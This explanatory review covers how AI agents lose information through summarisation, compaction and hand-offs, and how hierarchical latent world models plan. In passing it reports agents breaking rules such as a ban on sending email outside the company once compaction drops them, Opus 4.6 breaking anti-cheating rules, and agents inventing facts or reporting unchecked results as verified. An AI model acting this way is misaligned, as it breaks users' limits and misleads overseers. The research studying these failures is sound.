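The *Bloom filter*, introduced in 1970, is a good solution. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several *hash functions* turn any item into positions in the row that look random but are always the same for that item. To record an item, a program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up an item, the program checks those bits and answers "yes" if all of them are 1 and "no" otherwise. A recorded item always gets a "yes", but an unrecorded item occasionally does too, because other items may have set the same bits. This error is called a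 *false positive*.

In the worst case, any method that never misses a recorded item needs at least *N* log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits, where *N* is the number of items and ε is the false positive rate. For 15,000 items and a 1% rate, the minimum is 15,000 × 6.64, or about 100,000 bits. That is 6,000 tokens at 16.6 bits per token. A Bloom filter takes about 1.44 times the minimum, or roughly 8,700 tokens.

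The list in the test contained 15,000 web addresses and was about 500,000 tokens long, so a text 1.2% as long could in theory answer almost every question about whether an address was on the list. This would be the most efficient summary for such questions, but its tokens would look random and no person could read them. It is unknown whether a language model could decode the text without help from a program.

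The researchers gave the list to Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8. In the prompt, they explained that the model would have to answer membership questions from its summary, and told it to use whatever representation would work best. They then asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list, and ran the whole test three times.

| Method | Size in bits | Wrong answers |
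|---|---|---|
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280,000 | 2% |
| Claude's summary | about 14,000 | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |
| Bloom filter of the same size | about 14,000 | about 32% |
| Theoretical minimum at that size | about 14,000 | about 26% |
| Always answering "no" | 0 | 50% |

The summaries were no better than guessing. Each was under 1,900 characters, enough to list only about 30 of the addresses. Claude instead described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, malware downloads and sites about Quebec, and warned that it would make many mistakes.

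Such a description was bound to fail the test, because the unlisted addresses came from the same collection and were of the same kinds. It might have worked well for asking what the list mostly contained. Its short length was also much of the problem. With so few bits, even a perfect method would have been wrong a quarter of the time, and the prompt set no length limit. Tirmazi and colleagues caution that other models, prompts and services may do better.

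Small error rates also add up when a question requires many lookups. Suppose a user gives the agent a list of 100 software packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. If it uses none and each lookup has a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%.

### How lost information affects decisions

Losing information matters only if it leads to worse decisions. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, November 2026) connects information loss to decision quality in a system where a model rewrites a summary each time new text arrives and a separate agent acts on that summary.

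Let *H* be the full history, *Z* the summary, and *Y* the facts that determine how well the agent's actions turn out. The lost information about *Y* is *I*(*Y*; *H*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z*), the gap between the two sides of the data processing inequality. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), this gap is also how much worse an ideal forecaster would do with the summary than with the full history, under a standard way of scoring forecasts.

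Let *V*(*H*) be the best total reward an agent can expect with the full history, and *V*(*Z*) the best it can expect with the summary. Jeong and colleagues prove that

average of |*V*(*H*) − *V*(*Z*)| ≤ √2 · *R*<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)² · √*L*

Here *L* is the largest amount of information missing at any step, in units of about 1.44 bits. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward for one step. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count.

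If a summary loses nothing relevant, *L* is zero and the agent can do as well as it could with the full history. Otherwise the guarantee is weak. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and γ = 0.9, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so the difference can never exceed 20. The formula gives a limit below 20 only if the summary loses less than about 0.03 bits. The theorem is a good reason to train a model to lose less information, but it gives little indication of how much a realistic loss would reduce the agent's total reward.

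### Why rewarding prediction can lead to invention

The theorem suggests training a summarizer simply by rewarding it when *Y* is easy to predict from the summary. Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward alone leaves room for confabulation. The relevant facts often take up only a small part of the summary, and the reward doesn't depend on what fills the rest.

Suppose the reward depends on predicting whether the bearing of pump 4 will fail. A summary might correctly report that the pump overheated on three nights in a row and add that a technician heard a grinding noise. If the model invented the noise, and the noise adds nothing to what the overheating already suggests, the prediction is just as good and the reward is the same. The reward therefore does not discourage invented details, and language models readily produce plausible ones.

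Their remedy is a second reward for *consistency*. A separate model, called the critic, estimates how likely each token of the summary is when it can see the summarizer's input, and how likely the token is when it can't. The reward is the average of

log *q*(token | input) − log *q*(token | no input)

where *q* is the critic's estimated probability. A sentence about the overheating is much more likely given the sensor notes, so it scores well. A sentence about the grinding noise is no more likely with the notes than without them, so it scores zero or less.

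However, the input includes the previous summary. Once an invented noise appears in one summary, that summary counts as support for repeating it in the next. OpenAI's labelers had the same problem when they judged book summaries only against the lower-level summaries.

The researchers tested the method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the model read 338 scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens, up to 25 pieces per paper, and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answered five multiple-choice questions per paper using only the final summary. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and "insufficient information" scored 0. The other experiment used simulated conversations, in which the summary described the user's goals and preferences to an assistant that otherwise had only the latest messages.

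| Rewards used in training | Score on papers (%) | Contradicted claims, papers | Contradicted claims, conversations | User satisfaction compared with no summary (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 0.50% | 11.04% | −0.09 |
| Task success | 54.4 | 0.65% | 7.04% | −0.30 |
| Task success and prediction | 51.5 | 0.56% | 6.48% | −0.18 |
| Prediction and consistency | 50.3 | 0.78% | 10.53% | 0.00 |
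| All three (MaxIM) | 66.4 | 1.06% | 4.27% | +0.05 |

The full method scored best on the papers by a wide margin. It also kept more of the early details. On questions about the early sections of other papers, it scored 48.6%, compared with 32.2% for training on task success alone. With only 100 tokens, it scored 34.3%, more than the untrained model scored with 500.

The evidence about invention is mixed. In the conversations, adding the consistency reward cut contradicted claims from 6.48% to 4.27%. On the papers, contradicted claims rose slightly, although they were rare with every method in the table. Adding the prediction reward to task success didn't increase contradictions in either experiment. So invention is possible, but these results don't show that it usually happens.

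Another language model rated satisfaction, and its ratings suggest that a bad summary can be worse than none. Without any summary, the assistant averaged 8.58 out of 10. Training on task success alone made the summaries more accurate than the untrained model's, but satisfaction fell by 0.30. The full method raised it by only 0.05.

The researchers also tried training the model to choose what to keep. They had the untrained model write eight versions of each update, picked the one with the best immediate score for prediction and consistency, and trained the model on those versions. The trained model scored 29.1% on the papers, slightly below the untrained model. Details from the first pages can look valuable at the time and fill the summary, leaving no room for what comes later.

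### How losses add up over several levels

If each level loses a share ε of the facts it receives, the share lost after *k* levels is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each level loses 3% of the facts it receives, 14.1% of the original facts are gone after five levels, 26.3% after ten and 45.6% after twenty. This is the same calculation as for the false alarms above.

The formula is convenient because it needs only one number, which a developer could measure by testing a single level. But it assumes that the same rate applies at every later level and that lost facts never come back, and either assumption can be wrong.

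If the first level loses 3% of the facts because it always omits part numbers, the remaining facts may pass through the next four levels intact, making the total loss 3% instead of 14.1%. The loss rate also depends heavily on how much a level compresses. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites a test in which shortening a set of 2,000 facts by a factor of about 37 in one step made 60% of them unrecoverable.

Errors can also cause further errors. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model kept a running total of purchases and condensed its memory after each one. When the researchers planted a wrong subtotal at the first step, the error spread to later totals. Without a planted error, the model introduced none at any number of steps they tried. An average error rate would describe neither case well, because later errors depended on whether there was a first one.

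Under other conditions, errors fade. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) analyzes a memory made of numbers that gradually shrinks its old contents to make room for new ones. If each compression adds an error of at most 1 unit, and the memory halves its old contents between compressions, the total error can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 units. But this error is measured against an uncompressed memory that forgets at the same speed, so it doesn't include the old facts that fade from both.

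The best test of whether lost facts return is in Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026). Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played each game in turn, with one life each, and every agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Because Liu knew the rules, another model could check which rules each note stated correctly.

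With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time. The first notes contained 30% of the rules on average, so the formula predicts 19% for the fifth notes. Liu measured 50%. Rules that were missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time, and wrong ones were corrected at a similar rate. Including these gains raises the prediction to 48%.

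The gains were possible because every agent played the game and saw new evidence. A level that only rewrites the summary below it gets no new evidence. It might fill in a missing fact correctly, but by the data processing inequality it can't add information about *Y*.

Even with these gains, a chain of eight agents ended up only about where a single agent with its full history stood after four lives. Liu could state all the rules of every game in 300 characters, so the length of the notes wasn't the main obstacle. For the strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could also read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where each model had lost the most. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered 40%.

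Working out some of the rules took evidence from more than one agent's life. An agent that saw one piece of the evidence had no reason to write it down, so the next agent could not combine it with its own. Asking the agents to record what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open didn't help. Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

An option that takes less computation is to stop rewriting old conclusions. *ConCise* (2026) describes a system that adds each round's conclusions to a list and never condenses them again, so each fact is compressed only once, but the list keeps growing.

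In a small experiment, Colaco and Lahjouji had a model read a document containing twelve facts. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When it condensed its memory at intervals, it could recall between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end, depending on how often it had condensed. When it kept the original text and searched it for each question, it recalled about 95%.

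## What gets lost when summaries are repeated or handed on

During a task that takes hours, a harness may compact an agent's history many times. It usually does this when the history fills 90 to 95% of the context window, and the model doing the work normally writes the summary. The harness then starts a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue. The model writes the next summary from that one and the newer material.

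Each compaction adds a level to the system, even though the same model may write every summary. After ten compactions, an instruction from the first message is still in the context only if all ten summaries included it or someone restated it.

Besides omissions and confabulations, a summary can contain *overconfident generalizations*. If a log records that a pump overheated on two nights in March, the sentence "This pump overheats at night" turns two events into a rule. The evidence that errors build up over many levels is strongest for omissions.

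### Task scores after repeated compaction

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how compaction affects agents on long, realistic tasks. They ran every agent in OpenCode, an open-source harness, so that differences between harnesses would not influence the results. Three of their four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) have context windows of about a million tokens. The fourth, GPT-5.3-Codex, is older and has a window of 400,000 tokens. Newer models have since replaced all four.

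The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent reads a machine learning paper and writes code to reproduce its experiments. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a given test, such as a set of school math problems.

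The researchers varied the token count at which compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest setting, Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, every model averaged two compactions or fewer. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench at the higher settings and only 0.38 at the lowest, but its ProgramBench scores stayed level. Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much from run to run to support a conclusion.

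The team also compared five compaction methods, all starting at 160,000 tokens:

| Method | How it works | PaperBench scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | The working model summarizes its own history | GPT-5.4 0.59, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| Tool-output pruning | The harness also deletes older tool results | Close to self-summarization for all models |
| Filesystem offloading | The harness also saves the full history to a file, and the summary gives its location | GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24; the others barely changed |
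| Discarding reasoning | The harness removes the model's older reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; the others did not fall |
| Small-model summaries | The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; Opus 4.6 barely changed |

No method clearly beat self-summarization on any benchmark. Even the saved history, which in principle makes compaction lossless, brought no improvement, possibly because an agent has no reason to open the file unless it suspects something is missing. The methods that discarded more information lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points out of 100 and left others' unchanged, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will suit another.

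The experiment had two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed modest effects. It is still good evidence that capable agents often finish long tasks even when the harness discards their history several times.

### Instructions that disappear

Summaries can lose information even when the score is good. The ProgramBench prompt includes three rules against cheating, which appear once, in the first message. The agent must not copy the original program's source code or executable file, must not use the internet, and must write its own program rather than derive one from the original or write a wrapper around it.

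On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the prompt asked for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still stated each rule. One researcher labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgments, and the two agreed closely. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

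Models differed widely in how many of the three rules were missing from their summaries. Summaries by Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average and never lacked all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked all three. These differences probably explain part of the rise in missing rules from the first summary to the thirtieth, because the GPT models compacted far more often than Opus 4.6 and so wrote most of the later summaries. But losses can also build up within a run, because nothing in the agent's later work restates a rule once a summary has dropped it.

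Salle and colleagues also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and had a model extract 269 instructions that the users had given beforehand. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
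| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | Leave a certain file as it is | 36.8% |

So the summaries lost instructions on how to work about six times as often as instructions on what to build. With a second judge from a different model family, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the pattern was the same. Survival rates also depend on the test. In *Lost in Compaction* (2026), which Salle and colleagues cite, only about 17% of users' constraints survived. That test used mostly open-weight models with shorter context windows and simulated compaction by cutting histories off at 100,000 tokens.

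The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. To carry on, an agent needs the summary to include which feature to build next, but not that the user wanted to review each phase.

### Why files hide the loss

An agent that has forgotten most of its work can recover much of what a summary leaves out about the product by opening the files it has written. The code contains the features it has finished, the tests show which parts still fail, and any notes it made are still on disk.

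A ban on using the internet leaves no such trace in the finished source files, so if the summary omits it, the agent has nowhere else to find it. The benchmark score doesn't reveal the loss, because it measures whether the program works.

This is why Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly". In these benchmarks, the goal stays the same throughout, no user changes the instructions, and the agent's progress stays on disk. They contrast this with earlier results for a compacting agent built on GPT-5, which scored 70.5 on a web research test but only 0.1 on a test whose answers depended on almost every line of the input. A model that monitors a factory or a million conversations may be closer to the second case, since a pattern across many records may not be written down in any single file.

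### What agents do once a rule is gone

A missing rule does no harm if the agent never has a reason to break it. In the ProgramBench runs, agents broke a rule 0.6% of the time when the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the time when the summary had kept it. There were only 26 violations, all of the internet rule, and the difference could easily be chance. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive.

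Compaction was not the only cause of cheating. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction, when the full prompt was still in its context.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the question more directly by ending every episode with a request that the rule forbade. In one scenario, the agent must never send email outside the company. It does a series of harmless tasks, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks it to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the recipient's address, so no judge has to interpret what the agent did.

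Chen ran nine such scenarios with seven models, three times each. When the rule was fully visible, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of the episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, agents took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

The violations happened because the rule was missing from the summary. Three models judged whether the rule had survived in each of 81 episodes. Agents never broke the rule when it had survived, but broke it 40% of the time when it was missing. Chen also changed the summary directly, the test for causal use described earlier. GLM-5.1 violated the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. There were also no violations with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length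 of the history wasn't the problem.

Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the gap is large. In a layered system, even a model that reliably follows instructions can't follow one that the level below left out of its summary.

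Compaction raised violations of ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number by 6 points. Models learn such norms in training and tend to follow them without a reminder, whereas a company's own spending limit appears only in the context.

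Shorter summaries and repeated compaction both led to more violations. As Chen tightened the limit on the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a test of repeated compaction, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. The main experiment deliberately used tight word limits, so its 30% figure is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

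The rule's position mattered too. Compaction had no effect when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, because the harness left that message intact. The same rule was vulnerable when it came from a user, a memory file or a tool. Copying it back word for word after every compaction eliminated violations for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. A later section covers checks that catch a bad compaction after the fact.

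The studies by Chen and by Salle and colleagues are compatible, because the danger of losing a rule depends on how often the agent has a reason to break it. Every episode in Chen's test gave the agent such a reason, while the agents rebuilding a file manager in the study by Salle and colleagues seldom had one.

### Rewriting without shortening

A summary must leave things out because it is short, and the proofs in the previous section show limits on how much it can keep. But repeated rewriting can damage a text even when the model has all the space it needs. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) showed this with a version of the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next.

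The researchers had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. The texts came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and the prompt told the models to preserve all of the original meaning. To measure how much the meaning had changed, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each new English version into individual claims and check them against the original.

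One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The table shows the item as Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly translated it into Thai and back.

| Round | What the text describes |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stone slab falls off a lorry and causes damage of up to £50,000 to a car |
| 10 | A bus receives a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes loose from it |
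| 50 | A bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
| 100 | A small car receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |

The changes include misreadings, such as pounds becoming dollars, and inventions, such as an explosion. Once the explosion was in the text, an accurate translation had to repeat it. In the same way, an accurate summary in OpenAI's book system could repeat an error from the level below.

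Texts translated through French, German or Dutch lost facts slowly, while those translated through Thai lost the most. In the most complex setup, two models took turns translating through four languages before returning to English. After ten rounds, the original supported 5.4% of the claims, and after 100 rounds it supported about 4%. A constant loss of 25% per round would roughly match the first figure, but it would leave less than 1% by round 20. Nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds, so a rate measured over the first few would have predicted later losses poorly.

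The facts also eroded without translation, although more steadily, when the researchers asked models to rephrase 30 English news articles over and over.

A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any details, helped. So did a lower *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. With the temperature near zero and French as the other language, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. The text had probably reached a wording that the model could translate back and forth without changing it.

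These models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and none of them was summarizing. The experiments show that distortions can accumulate even when models are told to preserve everything, but not how quickly this would happen with a leading model in 2026.

### Unsupported additions in book summaries

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors that models made when summarizing novels, including how often they added things and how often they misread the text. The study used 16 recent books of about 100,000 tokens each. For each summary, a model received a whole book and a question about events or themes from one part of it.

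To grade the summaries, the researchers divided each book into sections of about 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o listed the central theme, supporting ideas and specific details of each section. On average, the summaries included about 86% of the central themes, half of the supporting ideas and only 17 to 25% of the details. Details from the middle of a book were especially likely to be missing.

GPT-4o also checked each sentence of a summary against the section the question was about. Of the sentences it marked unfaithful, 95% added something the section didn't support, and 5% misstated something in it, usually a relationship, name or number. Sentences that contradicted the source outright were extremely rare.

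The 95% figure is probably too high. The checker saw only one section of the book, so it could have counted a true statement about a later chapter as an unsupported addition. The same problem may have inflated the overall error rate, which was between 42 and 45% of sentences. The main models also date from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence that additions outnumber misreadings than of how common either is.

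If most errors are additions, checking gets harder. A reader can catch a misread name by comparing the sentence with the passage it came from. An invented event has no such passage, so the reader has to search everything the summary covers to be sure it was invented.

Deng and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version omitted more but added less unsupported material. It included 7 percentage points fewer of the listed facts, but the share of its sentences that the section supported was 13 points higher. A developer who measured only accuracy would therefore have preferred the reasoning version, despite its omissions.

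All these summaries were made in a single pass, so they can't show whether additions accumulate. The experiment with trained summarizers in the previous section did use repeated rewriting, but its evidence on invented claims was mixed.

### Losses between agents

In many systems, several agents divide the work. An *orchestrator*, the model in charge, plans the job and writes instructions for other agents, which start with an empty context. Those instructions are also an intermediate representation, and they may lack something the recipient needs. (Some experimental systems pass vectors between agents instead, which is the subject of the next section.)

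Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured one such loss in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that reviews contracts for violations of company policy. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a coding agent, which sees only the orchestrator's messages and any files already in the workspace.

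For some tasks, the finished program had to read attached documents from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions included this name, but in one attempt with Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator told the coding agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed, and its program looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the contract reviewer never saw the contracts.

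The same kind of loss occurred in 29 of 292 attempts, or about 10%. Of those 29, 24 were attempts at the contract reviewer, which was attempted 42 times and whose specification had no separate section on the input format. Contract reviewers with this loss scored 0.18 out of 1 on average, and the rest averaged 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, so part of that gap may be due to differences in the models' general ability.

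| Model | Field name lost, out of 18 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

The two models that never lost the field name suggest that better models may largely avoid this problem. But the researchers chose that name because a program can search for it. They could not count lost business rules or customer answers the same way, and they believe such losses explain some of the remaining difference between harnesses.

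Providing the specification as a file helped here too. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also attempted the tasks in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent read the specification from a file and wrote the program. None of those programs failed to read its attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their own coding agent the specification as a file, so it no longer depends on a paraphrase.

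### Errors that start early and show late

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that most failures in teams of agents don't begin with a bad hand-off. They studied 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems that answer research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of specialists. For each run, an instance of Claude read the full record and identified the earliest error whose consequences led to the failure.

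The most common starting point, in 42% of the runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made up a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed. Misread or ignored observations accounted for 11%, and faulty coordination between agents for 8%. In some CaptainAgent runs, for example, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, and the specialists never saw the original.

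More often, hand-offs spread an error that already existed. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In runs from the two main systems, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, though some errors took up to 126 steps. The few misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to become visible, compared with 5 for confabulated facts.

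In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. The information needed to avoid the failure was therefore often available, but no agent used it.

Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the original error. For instance, Magentic-One's orchestrator could detect that the team was stuck in a loop, but it would choose a new action while keeping the assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop would return in another form.

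The sample includes only failed runs, so the study can't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself in time may have succeeded and been left out. The labels also come from a language model, Claude, with no second set from human annotators. Earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. When the two differed, Claude usually placed the error earlier, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan.

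One finding comes from a text search of all 58 Magentic-One records, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. A content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Someone who read only the answer could not have known that.

### Which errors accumulate

An experiment can show that errors accumulate only if it follows the same material through several levels. The best evidence of this kind concerns omitted instructions, because both the ProgramBench runs and Chen's repeated compactions followed specific rules from one summary to the next. The translation chains are the clearest case for confabulations, but they involved small models and no summarizing. Wang and colleagues add that an agent's false belief can persist for many steps and cause further mistakes, even if no new confabulations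 appear.

None of these studies counted overconfident generalizations separately. There is good reason to expect them to build up, since "possibly" is an easy word to cut, and the next summarizer then can't tell a guess from a finding. But later summarizers can also overlook a doubt that is still in the text. In 14 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example by asking others to verify a result, and nobody acted on it. In another run, an agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", and then reported the gyms as verified.

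## Levels that exchange vectors instead of words

In the systems described so far, a person with access could have read almost everything that passed between levels, but nobody can read the latent vectors that levels exchange in other systems. Engineers accept this because the sending model doesn't have to turn its computation into sentences first. An auditor can still use probes to look for information in the vectors, and test whether that information affects the receiving model's output.

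### How H-JEPA plans in layers

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change in response to actions, which lets a robot try out plans before it moves. In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues describe a world model with up to four levels. The name stands for "hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architecture". A JEPA predicts the latent vector of a future camera image instead of the image itself, so it doesn't have to get every pixel right.

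Level 1 encodes each camera image as a vector. Each higher level takes vectors from the level below at a coarser time step and encodes them again:

*z*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) = *E*<sub>1</sub>(image at time *t*)

*z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*t*) = *E*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*z*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>(*s* · *t*))

Here *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*t*) is the vector at level ℓ and time *t*, *E*<sub>ℓ</sub> is that level's encoder, and *s* is the stride. The stride was 2 in the simulated experiments, so the level-2 vector for time 3 comes from the level-1 vector for time 6. The full formula lets an encoder combine several neighboring vectors, but in every experiment the encoders used only one, so the upper levels skip the states in between. One step covers 5 simulator steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. A separate encoder condenses the actions taken during an upper-level step into one short vector, called a *macro-action*.

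At each level, a predictor *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> learns to predict the next vector. Training reduces the prediction loss, which is the average over *t* of

‖*F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(recent vectors, recent actions) − *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*t* + 1)‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the differences between the predicted and actual entries are squared and added up. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make this loss zero and be useless, so a second training term keeps the vectors spread out. Because the encoders and predictors train together, an encoder can also lower the loss by leaving out whatever its level can't predict.

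Planning runs from the top down:

1. The system encodes the current image and an image of the goal at every level.
2. The top level searches for macro-actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal's vector.
3. The first state predicted along that plan becomes a subgoal for the level below. The lower level searches for actions whose predicted result matches the subgoal, once the upper level's encoder has converted that result into its own kind of vector.
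4. The process repeats down to level 1, which produces the actual commands. The robot carries out 10 simulator steps, and the system plans again.

A subgoal is itself a vector, so an observer can't read from it where the top level is sending the robot. Zhang and colleagues trained separate decoders that turn these vectors into images for people to look at, but the planner never uses the images.

The largest improvement was in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a place shown in an image. A single-level model reached the goal in 18% of attempts, and a three-level hierarchy reached it in 73% while using less computation for planning. The table gives success rates on 50 tasks per environment, averaged over three training runs.

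| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| FourRoom (a dot moves between rooms) | 40.7% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| OGBench Cube (an arm moves a cube) | 32.0% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Push-T (a disk pushes a T-shaped block) | 40.0% | 45.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |

More levels did not always help. Results were worst on Push-T, probably because its recordings are short. A deeper model needs longer training clips, so the four-level model could use only 14% as many clips as the single-level one.

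The improvement comes partly from splitting a long route into short stretches and partly from giving each level its own kind of vector. On AntMaze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a hierarchy that used the same time steps but shared one kind of vector across all levels. A likely reason is that the goal is a place, while a level-1 vector also describes the ant's legs. An ant in the right place with its legs in a different position can look far from the goal at level 1 and close to it at level 3.

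### What the upper levels drop

To find out what each level retained, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of four-level models. In AntMaze, the probes could recover the ant's position accurately at every level, but recovered its joint angles and speeds less and less accurately at higher levels. FourRoom contains a second dot that is irrelevant to the task. The probes also recovered this dot's position less well at higher levels, but could still recover the position of the dot the system controlled.

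The researchers attribute this to what each level can predict. The distractor moves smoothly except for a jump to a random place about every 35 simulator steps. A level-1 prediction covers 5 steps and usually contains no jump, while a level-4 prediction covers 40 and usually contains at least one. The top level can't predict where the distractor will end up, so training does little to make its encoder record the distractor's position. The ant's pose is also hard to predict far ahead, because its legs swing back and forth many times while its position changes slowly.

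Zhang and colleagues then measured the ratio between the speeds at which the fastest and slowest parts of each environment change. In AntMaze, FourRoom and a humanoid simulation, the ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7, and the second level lost information about the fast part. In Push-T, OGBench Cube and DROID, a collection of real robot-arm videos, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and the second level lost little information about either part. This is a correlation across six datasets. They acknowledge that speed is only a rough guide to predictability, since a fast but regular motion can be easy to predict.

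The prediction loss doesn't account for what matters to a user. In the DROID videos, the room, lighting and objects vary between videos but stay the same within each one, so they are very easy to predict. Without an extra training term, the encoder produced vectors that captured the scene but left out the robot arm, and the resulting plans were no better than leaving the arm still. The fix was to also train the model to infer the action between two successive vectors, which it can't do if the vectors leave out the arm.

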